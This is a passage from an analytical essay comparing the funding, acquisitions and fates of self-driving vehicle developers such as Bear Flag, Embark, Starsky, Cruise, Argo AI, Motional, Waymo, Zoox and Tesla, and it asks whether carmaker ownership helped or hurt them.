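Changing the rule to include Teleo, Flux Auto and Red Barn Robotics would bring the total to 12 companies, but vehicle makers would still have bought only two. Teleo had raised $29.8 million by 2024, and a company called Havoc bought it on 11 March 2026, according to the jobs site Simplify.

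### Bear Flag Robotics and John Deere

Bear Flag is the closest parallel to Cruise. Igino Cafiero built its first prototype for a relative's rock quarry and switched to farming when Californian orchard owners took an interest, according to Wharton Magazine's *Bear Flag Robotics*. He and Aubrey Donnellan founded the company in 2017 and entered Y Combinator that autumn.

Like Cruise's abandoned RP-1, Bear Flag's product was a kit, which added sensors, actuators and software to tractors that farmers already owned. The idea suited tractors much better than Audis because a tractor moves slowly through a private field with no traffic lights and few people in the way. Farmers may also pay for automation because there aren't enough workers at planting or harvest time. One person could supervise several tractors, so the kit could save labour even if it couldn't drive on public roads.

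The company needed little money by the standards of automated driving. It received $120,000 from Y Combinator, then $3.5 million in 2018 and $7.9 million about two years later, according to Bear Flag Robotics' *Partners in Growth*. The venture firm True Ventures backed both later rounds. The total is $11.5 million, but it may be nearly $1 million higher, because Wharton Magazine reported at least $4.5 million in funding before the $7.9 million round.

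Deere, the American maker of farm machinery, got to know Bear Flag through a programme for startups with technology that might help its customers. From 2019 Bear Flag's engineers met Deere's tillage team to work out how a tractor could prepare soil without a driver. By the time of the sale, Bear Flag's system was running on a "limited number of farms" (John Deere, 2021). Deere announced on 5 August 2021 that it would pay $250 million for the company, nearly 22 times what Bear Flag had raised, compared with about 31 times for GM's payment at closing for Cruise.

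Deere's reasons resembled GM's. Its chief technology officer, Jahmy Hindman, praised Bear Flag's engineers and wanted to combine their work with Deere's. The team stayed in Silicon Valley, as Cruise's had stayed in San Francisco. Robotics 24/7's *John Deere Buys Bear Flag Robotics to Expand Farm Automation* places it there alongside two other Deere units, John Deere Labs and Blue River Technology.

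Hindman also mentioned Deere's dealers, who already sell tractors to farmers and repair them. Deere could offer Bear Flag's technology to existing customers through these dealers, whereas GM had to build a taxi company from nothing. GM took an approach like Deere's only in December 2024, when it decided to put automated driving into vehicles it sells. The statements from Deere and Bear Flag date from the sale, so they explain why Deere expected the purchase to work but don't show how well it did.

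### Embark's listing and sale

Embark tried to stay independent by going public. Alex Rodrigues, Brandon Moak and Michael Skupien took it through Y Combinator in Winter 2016. According to Y Combinator's *Embark Trucks*, it was the first company to send a self-driving truck from coast to coast and the first to pass 100,000 miles of self-driving trucking on public roads.

In 2021 Embark agreed to merge with Northern Genesis Acquisition Corp. II, a blank-cheque company. Such a company has no business of its own and raises money by listing on the stock market. It then looks for a private company to merge with, which gets the cash and the listing. A self-driving startup could raise hundreds of millions of dollars at once this way, instead of having to persuade venture investors every year or two.

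The merger valued Embark's shares at $5.16 billion, according to Husch Blackwell, the blank-cheque company's law firm. That included about $614 million in expected cash, of which $414 million was already in a trust account and $200 million would come from private investors. Embark would receive at most $414 million from the trust, because shareholders in a blank-cheque company can ask for their money back before the merger.

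Embark went public on Nasdaq through a merger in November 2021. Sixteen months later it was laying off about 70% of its staff and closing its offices in Southern California and Houston. In May 2023 it agreed to sell itself to Applied Intuition for about $71 million in cash, according to Truckinginfo's *Applied Intuition Acquires Embark Technology*. The price was 1.4% of Embark's value in the merger agreement and less than an eighth of the cash it had hoped to raise from the merger.

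Embark's buyer, Applied Intuition, sells software for developing and testing automated vehicles, and had 17 of the 20 largest carmakers as customers. It wanted Embark's internal tools, data and software to improve those products. Embark's 24 test trucks went out of service as part of the deal, according to FreightWaves' *Embark Technology goes private in $71M deal*.

By then those trucks had driven more than 1.5 million highway miles under automated control, always with supervision. Embark had planned to offer its software to truck manufacturers, and in December 2022 it delivered one equipped truck to the trucking company Knight-Swift. The listing had given Embark a high valuation well before it had a driverless product, and when money ran short, no truck maker bought the company the way GM and Deere had bought other startups.

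### Why Starsky Robotics closed

Starsky Robotics had a more modest plan. Its trucks would drive themselves on the highway, and a person in an office would steer them by remote control on the local streets at either end. The software therefore never had to handle city traffic, the hardest part of the problem. The system was nowhere near level 5 automation, though some trade coverage called it that, because the trucks needed a human for part of every trip.

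Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, the chief executive of Starsky Robotics, co-founded the company in 2015. In 2018 a Starsky truck drove with nobody inside on a closed road, and in 2019 one did so on a highway open to traffic. Seltz-Axmacher described the 2019 truck as the first to do this.

Starsky raised about $21 million in total. Y Combinator invested again in its largest round, which raised $16.5 million in March 2018. *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) reported that a further $20 million round collapsed in November 2019. The company put most of its employees on leave and looked for a buyer. FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations* reported that it found neither a buyer nor new investment. In March 2020, Seltz-Axmacher announced that Starsky was closing and selling its patents and other assets.

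In a published account, Seltz-Axmacher blamed "timing, more than anything else", by which he meant that investors had lost patience with the whole field. In 2015 they had expected software trained on examples to keep improving at an accelerating rate. Instead, he argued, each improvement cost more than the last, because the situations the software still handled badly were rare and therefore hard to collect data on. Disappointing stock market listings by technology companies and an 18-month slump in trucking also made fundraising harder.

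He also wrote that investors disliked funding a haulage company, which Starsky had become by running its own trucks. But he thought that selling the technology to other hauliers would have been worse. Truckinginfo's *Starsky Robotics Takes Its Final Bow* quotes him as writing that haulage companies "aren't great technology customers" and that nobody knew how to buy a robot on which lives depended. Even with perfect technology, he expected it to take years to put enough trucks on the road to make a profit. He also complained that investors gave Starsky no credit for its heavy spending on safety.

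Embark's record supports part of the account given by Starsky's founder, though a founder whose company has failed has an obvious reason to blame timing. Embark planned to supply software to truck makers instead of running a haulage business and raised far more money than Starsky, but it still could not survive.

Seltz-Axmacher's forecasts were less accurate. He thought computers would probably match human drivers only at level 3, which Waymo's driverless taxis have since disproved. He also expected money to leave the field over the next two years, but Embark got its $5.16 billion valuation the following year. Money did eventually leave self-driving trucks, but too late for Starsky to benefit from its caution.

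Starsky couldn't raise $20 million, about what Cruise lost in a week that year. Starsky's backers had to decide whether a driverless truck business was worth funding for another round, while GM and its partners were already paying for a much more expensive programme at Cruise.

### May Mobility and the later batches

Of the nine companies, May Mobility, from the Summer 2017 batch, is the largest that is still independent. It has raised $309.6 million, according to Failory's *Top 100 Automotive Startups to Watch in 2026*, and Toyota is one of its main investors. May Mobility accepted investment from a carmaker without being bought by one, an arrangement Vogt turned down for Cruise when GM offered to invest in 2016.

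May Mobility calls its model autonomy as a service. Its partners are responsible for the vehicles, depots and routine maintenance, while May Mobility supplies the driving system and runs the automated part of the service. It has given more than 550,000 rides over 1.1 million miles, an average of about two miles per ride. It has launched driverless services in Grand Rapids and Eden Prairie, and works with Lyft in Atlanta.

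In September 2026 May Mobility agreed to go public by merging with a blank-cheque company, as Embark had done five years earlier. The deal values the business at about $1.4 billion and could raise up to $337 million (Nordqvist, 2026, *May Mobility agrees $1.4B SPAC deal, bets on asset-light robotaxi model*). The companies expected to complete it by the end of 2026.

| If the shareholders of the blank-cheque company | Cash for May Mobility | How long it lasts at the 2025 rate |
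|---|---|---|
| All keep their shares | $337 million | 3.6 years |
| Withdraw half the trust account | $228.5 million | 2.5 years |
| Withdraw the whole trust account | $120 million | 1.3 years |

These figures exclude fees and May Mobility's existing cash. They are based on its spending in 2025, when it spent about $93 million more than it took in and had revenue of roughly $10 million. The company is targeting a long-term gross margin of up to 70%, compared with 27% in 2025.

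May Mobility's plans have grown since then. On 12 November, May Mobility (2026) announced that it would put its system into the ID. Buzz, Volkswagen's electric van. According to Stumpf's *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi*, it wants to launch 10,000 vans over five years, starting in 2028. If each van cost $50,000, the fleet would cost $500 million excluding sensors, more than May Mobility has raised in nine years. The plan depends on whether partners such as Uber and Lyft, or the firms that manage cars for them, will pay for it.

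Companies from the batches since 2019 have had quieter histories. Hypermile, a London startup, sold a cruise control system that monitored traffic and road slope, which the company claimed cut a truck's diesel use by 11%. It raised $1.5 million in 2021 from Y Combinator, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others. Hypermile hoped to progress to level 3 trucks, much as Cruise had hoped to progress from the RP-1 to driverless cars, but it was sold before it got there. Mars Auto, from the Winter 2019 batch, is still working on long-haul trucks in Seoul with a staff of 15.

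Y Combinator's newest startups seem to focus on machines other than self-driving cars. The 2026 companies near the top of its industrial list build general-purpose robots, drones and tools for training them.

### What accelerator money can and can't pay for

Y Combinator's money makes it possible to start a self-driving company but covers little of the cost of running one. The $120,000 that Bear Flag received would cover about 11 hours of May Mobility's spending in 2025, or 23 minutes of Cruise's losses in 2023. All the money Bear Flag ever raised would have covered about six weeks of May Mobility's spending.

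Y Combinator's programme helps startups most when they have a prototype and a few engineers, because it introduces them to investors, as it did for Cruise. True Ventures backed Bear Flag the year Bear Flag finished the programme. An accelerator can invest again later, as Y Combinator did in Starsky, but it spreads its money over hundreds of companies and can't fund one of them through years of losses.

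Only a few kinds of backer can fund a driverless taxi service until its fares cover the costs. According to *Uber reportedly commits $500m to robotaxi startup Nuro* (Vimal, 2026), Uber alone has committed close to $500 million to Nuro, a robotaxi developer from outside Y Combinator, though some of the money depends on Nuro meeting milestones. That is more than 4,000 times what Y Combinator invested in Bear Flag.

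An early sale can suit the accelerator well, because the buyer pays the early investors before the most expensive years and covers the later costs. If Y Combinator had held its usual 7% of Bear Flag, the stake would have been worth up to $17.5 million at the sale, before allowing for dilution by later investors. The same share of Embark would have been worth as much as $361 million at the merger valuation, but no more than $5 million when Applied Intuition bought the company.

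A founder can also choose a business that needs less money. Aseon Labs, the depot startup under the self-driving tag, joined Y Combinator in 2026 and has five employees. It builds pods where robotaxis can charge and be cleaned near their passengers, while its customers pay for the cars and the driving software.

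## Carmaker-owned, technology-owned and independent developers compared

Most of the money spent on self-driving cars went to companies that never went through Y Combinator. Carmakers owned some of them, technology companies owned others, and a few stayed independent. The table compares Cruise with the main ones.

| Developer | Owner or main backer | Year and price or funding | Position in late 2026 |
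|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | GM | Bought 2016, $581 million at closing | Robotaxi business closed December 2024 |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | Funded from 2017, valued at $7.25 billion in 2020 | Closed October 2022 |
| nuTonomy, now Motional | Delphi, a parts supplier, then Hyundai | Bought 2017, about $450 million | Driverless paid rides in Las Vegas since 2 December |
| Level 5 | Toyota, which bought it from Lyft | Bought 2021, $550 million | Absorbed into Toyota's software company |
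| Tesla | Its own programme | – | Robotaxis in nine areas, one with supervising drivers |
| Waymo | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Began inside Google in 2009 | About 4,000 cars, over 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Zoox | Amazon | Bought 2020, reportedly over $1.2 billion | Driverless rides, with federal permission to charge since July |
| Otto | Uber | Bought 2016, $680 million | Trucks stopped 2018, Uber's car unit sold 2020 |
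| Aurora | Stock market | Listed 2021 | Self-driving trucks |
| Nuro | Private investors and Uber | Close to $500 million committed by Uber | Supplies driving systems to partners |
| Wayve | Private investors | $1.05 billion round in 2024 | Supplies driving software to carmakers |
| Pony.ai | Stock market | Listed 2024 | Robotaxis, mainly in China |
| WeRide | Stock market | Listed 2024 | Robotaxis in China and the Middle East |

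Argo AI is the closest parallel to Cruise. Ford backed it within a year of GM's purchase of Cruise and, like GM, spent years on driverless taxis before moving the engineers to driver assistance.

### Ford, Volkswagen and Argo AI

Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo in Pittsburgh in late 2016. Salesky had run hardware for Google's self-driving project, and Rander had worked on Uber's. A few months later Ford promised them $1 billion over five years, although Argo had almost no staff and nothing to demonstrate.

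In July 2019 Volkswagen agreed to join Ford as an equal shareholder in Argo, and each ended up with about 39%. Lyft held about 2%, and the founders and employees held the rest. Volkswagen described its contribution as $2.6 billion, but much of that was not cash.

| Payment | Amount | What Argo received |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's 2017 commitment | $1.0 billion | Cash |
| Volkswagen's new funding | $1.0 billion | Cash |
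| Volkswagen's self-driving company in Munich | $1.6 billion | More than 200 employees and their work |
| Volkswagen's purchase of Argo shares from Ford | $0.5 billion | Nothing, because the money went to Ford |

When the deal closed in June 2020, VentureBeat reported that Argo had raised $3.6 billion, the sum of the first three rows. Excluding the Munich company, the two carmakers had committed $2 billion in cash, less than Cruise lost from 2017 to 2019.

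Argo was to develop the driving system, and Ford and Volkswagen would each build it into their own vehicles for taxi rides and deliveries in dense cities. The two carmakers remained competitors in everything else. Kyle Vogt had feared that one carmaker's investment in Cruise would deter others, but at Argo a second carmaker paid to join. Sharing Argo halved each owner's costs, but if one left, the other would have to pay for everything or find a new partner.

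Argo, like other developers, was late. Ford had aimed to have level 4 cars by 2021, according to Business Insider. In May 2022 Argo began running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin, at first for its own employees. Five months later Ford announced that it was closing the company.

Ford's executives explained the decision to analysts on 26 October 2022, in Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). Jim Farley, the chief executive, said the industry had put an estimated $100 billion into level 4 driving, yet "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". John Lawler, the finance chief, thought a meaningful business was more than five years away. Farley also cited the cost of depots, maps, a large fleet, a consumer service, and human drivers to fill in when the weather was too bad for the cars.

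Ford had always planned to cover part of the cost by selling Argo shares to the public, Farley said, but by 2022 investors were much less willing to buy them. Ford looked for other partners and money. Fortune (2022) reported that Argo found no new investors, and that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to withdraw too.

Argo was probably close to needing another large payment, which may be why the question came up that autumn. It had about 2,000 employees by the end. If each cost $200,000 a year, including space and equipment, Volkswagen's $1 billion would have covered them for roughly two and a half years. Ford closed Argo two years and four months after the Volkswagen deal. Argo had fewer employees in 2020, so the money would have lasted longer, but it also had to buy and run test cars.

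Ford had $32 billion in cash and could have made that payment. Lawler told analysts "we are not capital constrained", but he wanted to spend the money on driver assistance, which he expected to reach more customers and earn a return sooner. Doug Field, who ran advanced product development, was more worried about engineers than capital. Ford wanted Argo's people to work on its ideas for eyes-off driving.

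An analyst asked whether Ford was giving up because it had fallen behind. Farley answered that Argo's position against its competitors mattered less than Ford's confidence in its own software and staff. Farley had an obvious reason to say this, since Ford was closing Argo, but Ford did not describe Argo as weak and wanted to hire several hundred of Argo's employees.

Ford wrote down its stake in Argo by $2.7 billion and reported a quarterly loss of $827 million. Most of the write-down was a reversal of earlier paper gains, not money Ford had spent. Ford had booked a gain of $3.5 billion on its shares in 2020, when Volkswagen's investment put a high price on Argo, and the write-down erased much of it. Ford also wrote off about $500 million in cash, according to Courthouse News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*. That is what Ford would have had left in Argo after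 investing $1 billion and receiving $500 million from Volkswagen for shares. If that figure is right, Ford's direct cash loss was about a twentieth of what GM put into Cruise, not counting whatever Ford spent on robotaxis within its own business.

Argo told employees at a company meeting that some would get offers from Ford or Volkswagen and the others would receive severance pay with two bonuses, The Robot Report wrote. In March 2023 Ford set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, to develop eyes-off highway driving, with about 550 employees (Ford (2023)). They made up roughly a quarter of Argo's staff and stayed in Pittsburgh, according to Carsifu's *Ford creates new unit to develop semi-autonomous driving tech*. GM kept about the same proportion of Cruise's peak staff after its layoffs in February 2025.

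Volkswagen turned to Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, for the driving system in its ID. Buzz van, which Argo had been testing. Salesky and Rander started a self-driving truck company, Stack AV, with money from SoftBank.

The earlier return Ford expected from driver assistance has been slow to arrive. Farley told analysts to expect the new system with Ford's next electric cars, in about 2023 to 2025. In January 2026 Ford gave 2028 as the date for eyes-off driving, the same year as GM. By then Ford will have spent more than five years on the technology, which it chose over robotaxis because it expected them to take more than five years to become a business. The delay doesn't show that Argo would have made money. Waymo's passenger numbers have since shown that robotaxis can work at scale, but not that they can make a profit.

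### Motional and Level 5

nuTonomy, a startup from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was founded in 2013, the same year as Cruise. Delphi bought it in October 2017 and soon afterwards split in two, with nuTonomy going to the part called Aptiv. In 2020 Aptiv and Hyundai each took half of a new company, later named Motional, to which Aptiv contributed its self-driving business and Hyundai mostly cash.

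Four years later Aptiv stopped funding Motional. Motional paused its commercial service and cut about 40% of its staff, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). As at Argo, one of two owners had decided that the return was too far away. But Hyundai stayed, and in 2024 it spent more than $900 million on new funding for Motional and on some of Aptiv's shares in the company.

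Motional returned to Las Vegas in March 2026 with a human operator in each car, and on 2 December it removed the operators. Passengers book through Uber and pay the normal fare (Nam, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, 2026). The service is small. Neither company gave Modern Robotics a fleet size for *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026), and the cars don't yet go to the airport. Uber credits Motional with more than 130,000 rides in earlier pilot programmes, about as many as Waymo now provides in two days.

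The day after the launch, Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, acknowledged to reporters that the company was behind Tesla and Chinese carmakers in self-driving, and that cooperation between its hardware and software developers had slowed. Nam quotes him as saying that a traditional carmaker had "somewhat different ways of thinking" and that reconciling them took time. Vogt and Doug Parks had described the same trouble at GM. Chung expects Hyundai to catch up in about two years, helped by its record in vehicle safety.

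Toyota's purchase of Level 5, Lyft's self-driving division, is harder to judge. Lyft wanted to stop paying for the division, and in April 2021 Toyota agreed to buy it for $200 million upfront and $350 million over five years. About 300 people moved to Woven Planet, Toyota's software company. They have not launched a robotaxi service, but Toyota wanted engineers and data it could use across its cars, so this is not clearly a failure by Toyota's standards.

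### Alphabet, Amazon and Uber

Waymo is far ahead of every other American developer. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, compared with 3,871 in mid-2026, and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September it borrowed $5 billion to expand, on top of the $16 billion it raised in February. According to people who spoke to the news site Semafor, Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. It would have had to double its fleet in about ten weeks to meet the first target.

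Reports from September disagree on how many places Waymo serves. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities, Stumpf counted 15, and Herger (2026), in the German blog post *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan regions. The sources probably treat neighbouring cities differently. Herger also relays Bloomberg's more informative estimates of the fleet in each region. San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars and Los Angeles more than 900, together over half of the total, while some of the newest markets had only dozens.

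California requires robotaxi companies to report their rides, so the figures there are firmer. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That is roughly 24 rides per car per day, based on Bloomberg's fleet estimates. Hubbard also found that nearly half of Waymo's miles carried no passenger. At that rate, a vehicle that costs 17 cents a mile over its life costs almost 34 cents per paid mile. Waymo has shown that people will use robotaxis in large numbers, but its costs are much less certain.

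Amazon has also been patient with Zoox, which it bought in 2020. Zoox was then designing a small symmetrical vehicle with no steering wheel, similar to GM's Origin. Like GM, Zoox needed an exemption from federal safety rules. The regulator let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle on public roads in August 2025, and Zoox gave the public free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. It didn't get permission to charge until 30 July 2026, when it received the first such exemption for a purpose-built robotaxi (Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

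The exemption lets Zoox put up to 2,500 vehicles a year on the road for two years. Amazon had owned Zoox for six years before the company was allowed to charge for rides. Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August, according to *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (Inland News Today, 2026). It added its first airport service in September, according to *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone* (Williams, 2026). In November, its vehicles joined Uber's app.

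Uber, a technology company, also gave up developing its own self-driving vehicles. It bought Otto in August 2016, bringing in Anthony Levandowski, an Otto founder and former Google engineer. Waymo sued six months later, alleging that he had taken its trade secrets, and Uber settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. The next month, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber ended its truck programme that July but kept working on cars until December 2020, when it handed the car unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in that company as part of the deal. Uber now sells rides in other companies' robotaxis and invests in several of the developers.

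### Tesla

Tesla is the main evidence against the claim that carmakers can't develop self-driving cars. It makes its own cars and wrote its own driving software, starting with driver assistance that it sold to customers. GM turned to a similar step-by-step approach only after it closed Cruise's taxi service.

In November 2026 Tesla was carrying passengers in eight cities in Texas and Florida and in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a driver supervises each car under California's rules (Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Most of the cars were ordinary Model Ys. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, began service in Austin in September and in Dallas in November.

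Tesla said on 2 December that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The company didn't say whether that includes miles with a human supervisor. Even if none of the miles were supervised, Waymo has driven more than 20 times as far. Tesla's programme has so far shown that a carmaker can keep going and launch a service, but there is much less evidence that it can run one on Waymo's scale.

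### The independents

None of the five independents in the table has tried, as Cruise did, to build and run a large American taxi fleet with its own investors' money. Aurora works on trucks. Nuro began with a small delivery vehicle with no room for people, and in 2024 turned to supplying its driving system to other companies. Wayve, from London, sells software to carmakers and has announced a robotaxi project with Uber and Nissan. Nuro's and Wayve's partners provide the vehicles and pay for much of the service, as do May Mobility's.

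Pony.ai and WeRide are independent developers that run robotaxi fleets, mostly in China. Both listed on Nasdaq in late 2024 and in Hong Kong a year later, and each reported having more than 1,000 robotaxis around the start of 2026. They show that a developer can build a substantial fleet without a parent company, although a carmaker, Toyota, is a large investor in Pony.ai. An American startup couldn't necessarily have done the same, because Pony.ai and WeRide had local governments eager for the technology and lower costs for cars and engineers.

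### Four explanations for the early endings

Impatient shareholders are the usual explanation for why carmakers leave, but this fits only some cases. It fits Argo well, since Ford had the cash and still thought level 4 driving would matter one day, but stopped because the return was too distant. It doesn't fit Motional, which Hyundai kept funding after its partner left and after two years without a commercial service. GM is also hard to describe as impatient, since it put more than $10 billion into Cruise over eight years. Having a dominant shareholder doesn't explain the difference either. Alphabet's founders control just over half of its votes, but Ford left even though the Ford family has 40% of its votes.

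Unlike Alphabet, Ford and GM had another product that needed the same engineers. A carmaker can move a robotaxi team to driver assistance and sell the result in cars it already makes. If Alphabet closed Waymo, it would have no similar use for the team. A carmaker therefore loses less by stopping, and may stop earlier even when its shareholders are no less patient.

A second possibility is that the carmakers' developers were losing. This was true of Cruise by December 2024, when it had no driverless service and Waymo had several, and GM cited the competition. But by its owner's admission, Motional was further behind in 2026 than Cruise had been in 2023, and it launched anyway. Zoox has also carried on for years behind Waymo. A technical gap matters mainly if the owner expects the leader to take most of the market, and companies disagree about that. Cruise's gap was also partly a result of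 stopping, because its cars were off the road for most of the year in which GM was deciding whether they could catch up.

A serious crash is the most visible cause of Cruise's failure, because the suspension that followed shut it out of its main market. Argo had no comparable crash and closed a year before Cruise's crash happened. Uber had a worse crash and kept its car programme for another two and a half years. A crash can make an owner reconsider, but neither the timing nor the severity of the crashes predicts which companies survived.

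In 2016 a carmaker seemed a natural owner for a self-driving startup because it could build the cars. The economist David Teece set out the general argument in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), where he examined why inventors so often earn less from an invention than their imitators. EMI, a British music and electronics company, introduced the medical CT scanner in the early 1970s but left the business within a decade. General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment, did much better.

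General Electric had the sales and service operations that EMI lacked. Teece classified such complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. A generic asset, such as an ordinary factory, needs no adapting, and an inventor can hire it from several owners. An asset is specialised if either the invention depends on it or it is worth much more with the invention than without it. If only a few companies have such an asset, they can demand a large share of the profit, so an inventor has good reason to own it.

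A car factory has turned out to be closer to a generic asset. Waymo has bought vehicles from Chrysler and Jaguar, and its current suppliers are Hyundai and Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Zeekr's vans, which Waymo calls Ojai, became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Hyundai says it will make tens of thousands of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo. Motional, Hyundai's own robotaxi company, uses the same model, so Hyundai's ownership doesn't give it exclusive access to a car over Waymo, its largest competitor.

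Robotaxi fleets are also too small for a carmaker's scale to matter much. Waymo would need about 16,000 more cars than it had in October to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. GM sold more than 16,000 vehicles on an average day in 2019.

The specialised assets that robotaxis need are the ones Farley listed, such as maps and depots, plus trained remote assistance staff and regular passengers. Ford and GM had no head start in any of these. Argo's closure therefore fits the factory explanation. Ford's plants could have built its taxis but did nothing to reduce the costs that worried Farley most.

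Tesla doesn't fit, because it builds a purpose-designed car in its own factory and hopes that low vehicle costs will let it undercut Waymo. That may yet work, but so far a shortage of cars doesn't seem to be limiting its service. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November 2026, and riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Although riders' logs will miss some cars and some registered cars may be waiting to enter service, Tesla appears to be building Cybercabs faster than it puts them into service.

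Buying vehicles by contract also has risks. Aurora began driving trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board in spring 2025. Within weeks Paccar, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts, and Aurora agreed. Waymo's use of Zeekr vans exposes it to American restrictions on Chinese car technology. Cruise had no such problem with GM. But Waymo can reduce the risk by using several suppliers, which has far smaller drawbacks than being owned by one of them.

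Weak factory advantages explain why Ford and GM had so little to offset the cost of waiting, but not why a carmaker would close a programme in a particular month. The trouble Chung and Parks described in getting hardware and software engineers to work together also explains the former but not the latter. An owner with a factory has to manage that relationship inside the company, while Waymo can handle much of it through a purchase contract.

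### Whether GM bought Cruise to stop it

The threat to private car sales gave GM at least a possible motive for buying Cruise and shutting it down. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma named this practice in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), a study of drug development, where outsiders can see which projects a company continues after a purchase. Projects were less likely to continue if they overlapped with a drug the buyer already sold, especially if the buyer faced little competition. An estimated 5.3% to 7.4% of the purchases in the sample were killer acquisitions. Such deals were unusually common just below the price at which a buyer must notify the competition authorities.

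Cruise matches this pattern only in that it was bought and eventually closed. GM multiplied Cruise's staff by nearly 100 and let its losses rise almost every year until 2023, which a company that wanted to end the project would have had no reason to do. It also brought in SoftBank and Honda, who stood to lose money if GM closed the business. The price GM paid for Cruise was more than seven times the 2016 notification threshold of $78.2 million.

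Closing Cruise also couldn't have protected GM's car sales, because someone else was likely to offer robotaxis anyway. Google was ahead of Cruise both when GM bought the company and when GM closed it. It can't be ruled out that GM, without setting out to kill Cruise, closed it sooner than an independent owner would have because GM had an older business to protect. But by the end of 2024 GM had talked to outside investors for a year without a deal, so it isn't clear who else would have kept Cruise's taxis running.

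Lyft sold Level 5 to Toyota because it no longer wanted to fund the robotaxi work, though from outside the purchase looks more like a killer acquisition because that work disappeared into a carmaker within months. Lyft would otherwise probably have closed Level 5 or found another buyer, and it went on to offer rides in other developers' cars.

### Why the comparison is weak evidence

Carmakers or their suppliers took over or funded four outside developers in the table. Two have closed their robotaxi programmes, one became part of a software company, and one is operating. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of managers, cities, partners and luck, particularly when one of the developers had a crash that would have severely tested any owner.

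The developers also started at different times, and all of them needed many years to carry the public without a driver.

| Developer | Founded | First public driverless rides | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | January 2009 | October 2020 | nearly 12 years |
| Cruise | Late 2013 | February 2022 | about 8 years |
| Zoox | 2014 | September 2025 | about 11 years |
| nuTonomy, later Motional | 2013 | December 2026 | about 13 years |
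| Argo AI | Late 2016 | None before it closed in October 2022 | closed after 6 years |

Ford closed Argo at an age when none of the other four developers had carried the public without a driver either, so Argo's record by 2022 is a poor measure of how good it was. Cruise reached that milestone at the youngest age of the five. That counts in favour of GM's ownership if speed was the aim, but much less so given what happened in October 2023.

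The later starters could hire engineers trained at Google and buy cheaper sensors, which should have made them faster. But they needed their largest sums just as money was becoming harder to raise. Waymo had finished much of its early work by then, while Ford made its decision about Argo during the downturn. If Argo had needed its next large payment in 2021, it might have been able to list on the stock market, as Aurora and Embark did that year.

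Waymo accounts for most of the apparent advantage of technology companies. It started at least four years before any rival in the table above, and it had an owner with enormous advertising profits and much of the best early talent in the field. The only other technology-owned programmes in the comparison are Zoox, which has only just gained permission to charge fares, and Uber's, which was sold. Their record is not obviously better than that of the carmakers' programmes at Cruise, Argo, Motional and Tesla.

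The ranking also depends on the date of the comparison. In August 2023 Cruise had just won permission to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour, and Zoox was still two years from taking its first public passengers. In the summer of 2024 Motional would have counted as another carmaker's failure, because it had paused its service and cut its staff, but by 5 December 2026 it had been running a driverless service for three days.
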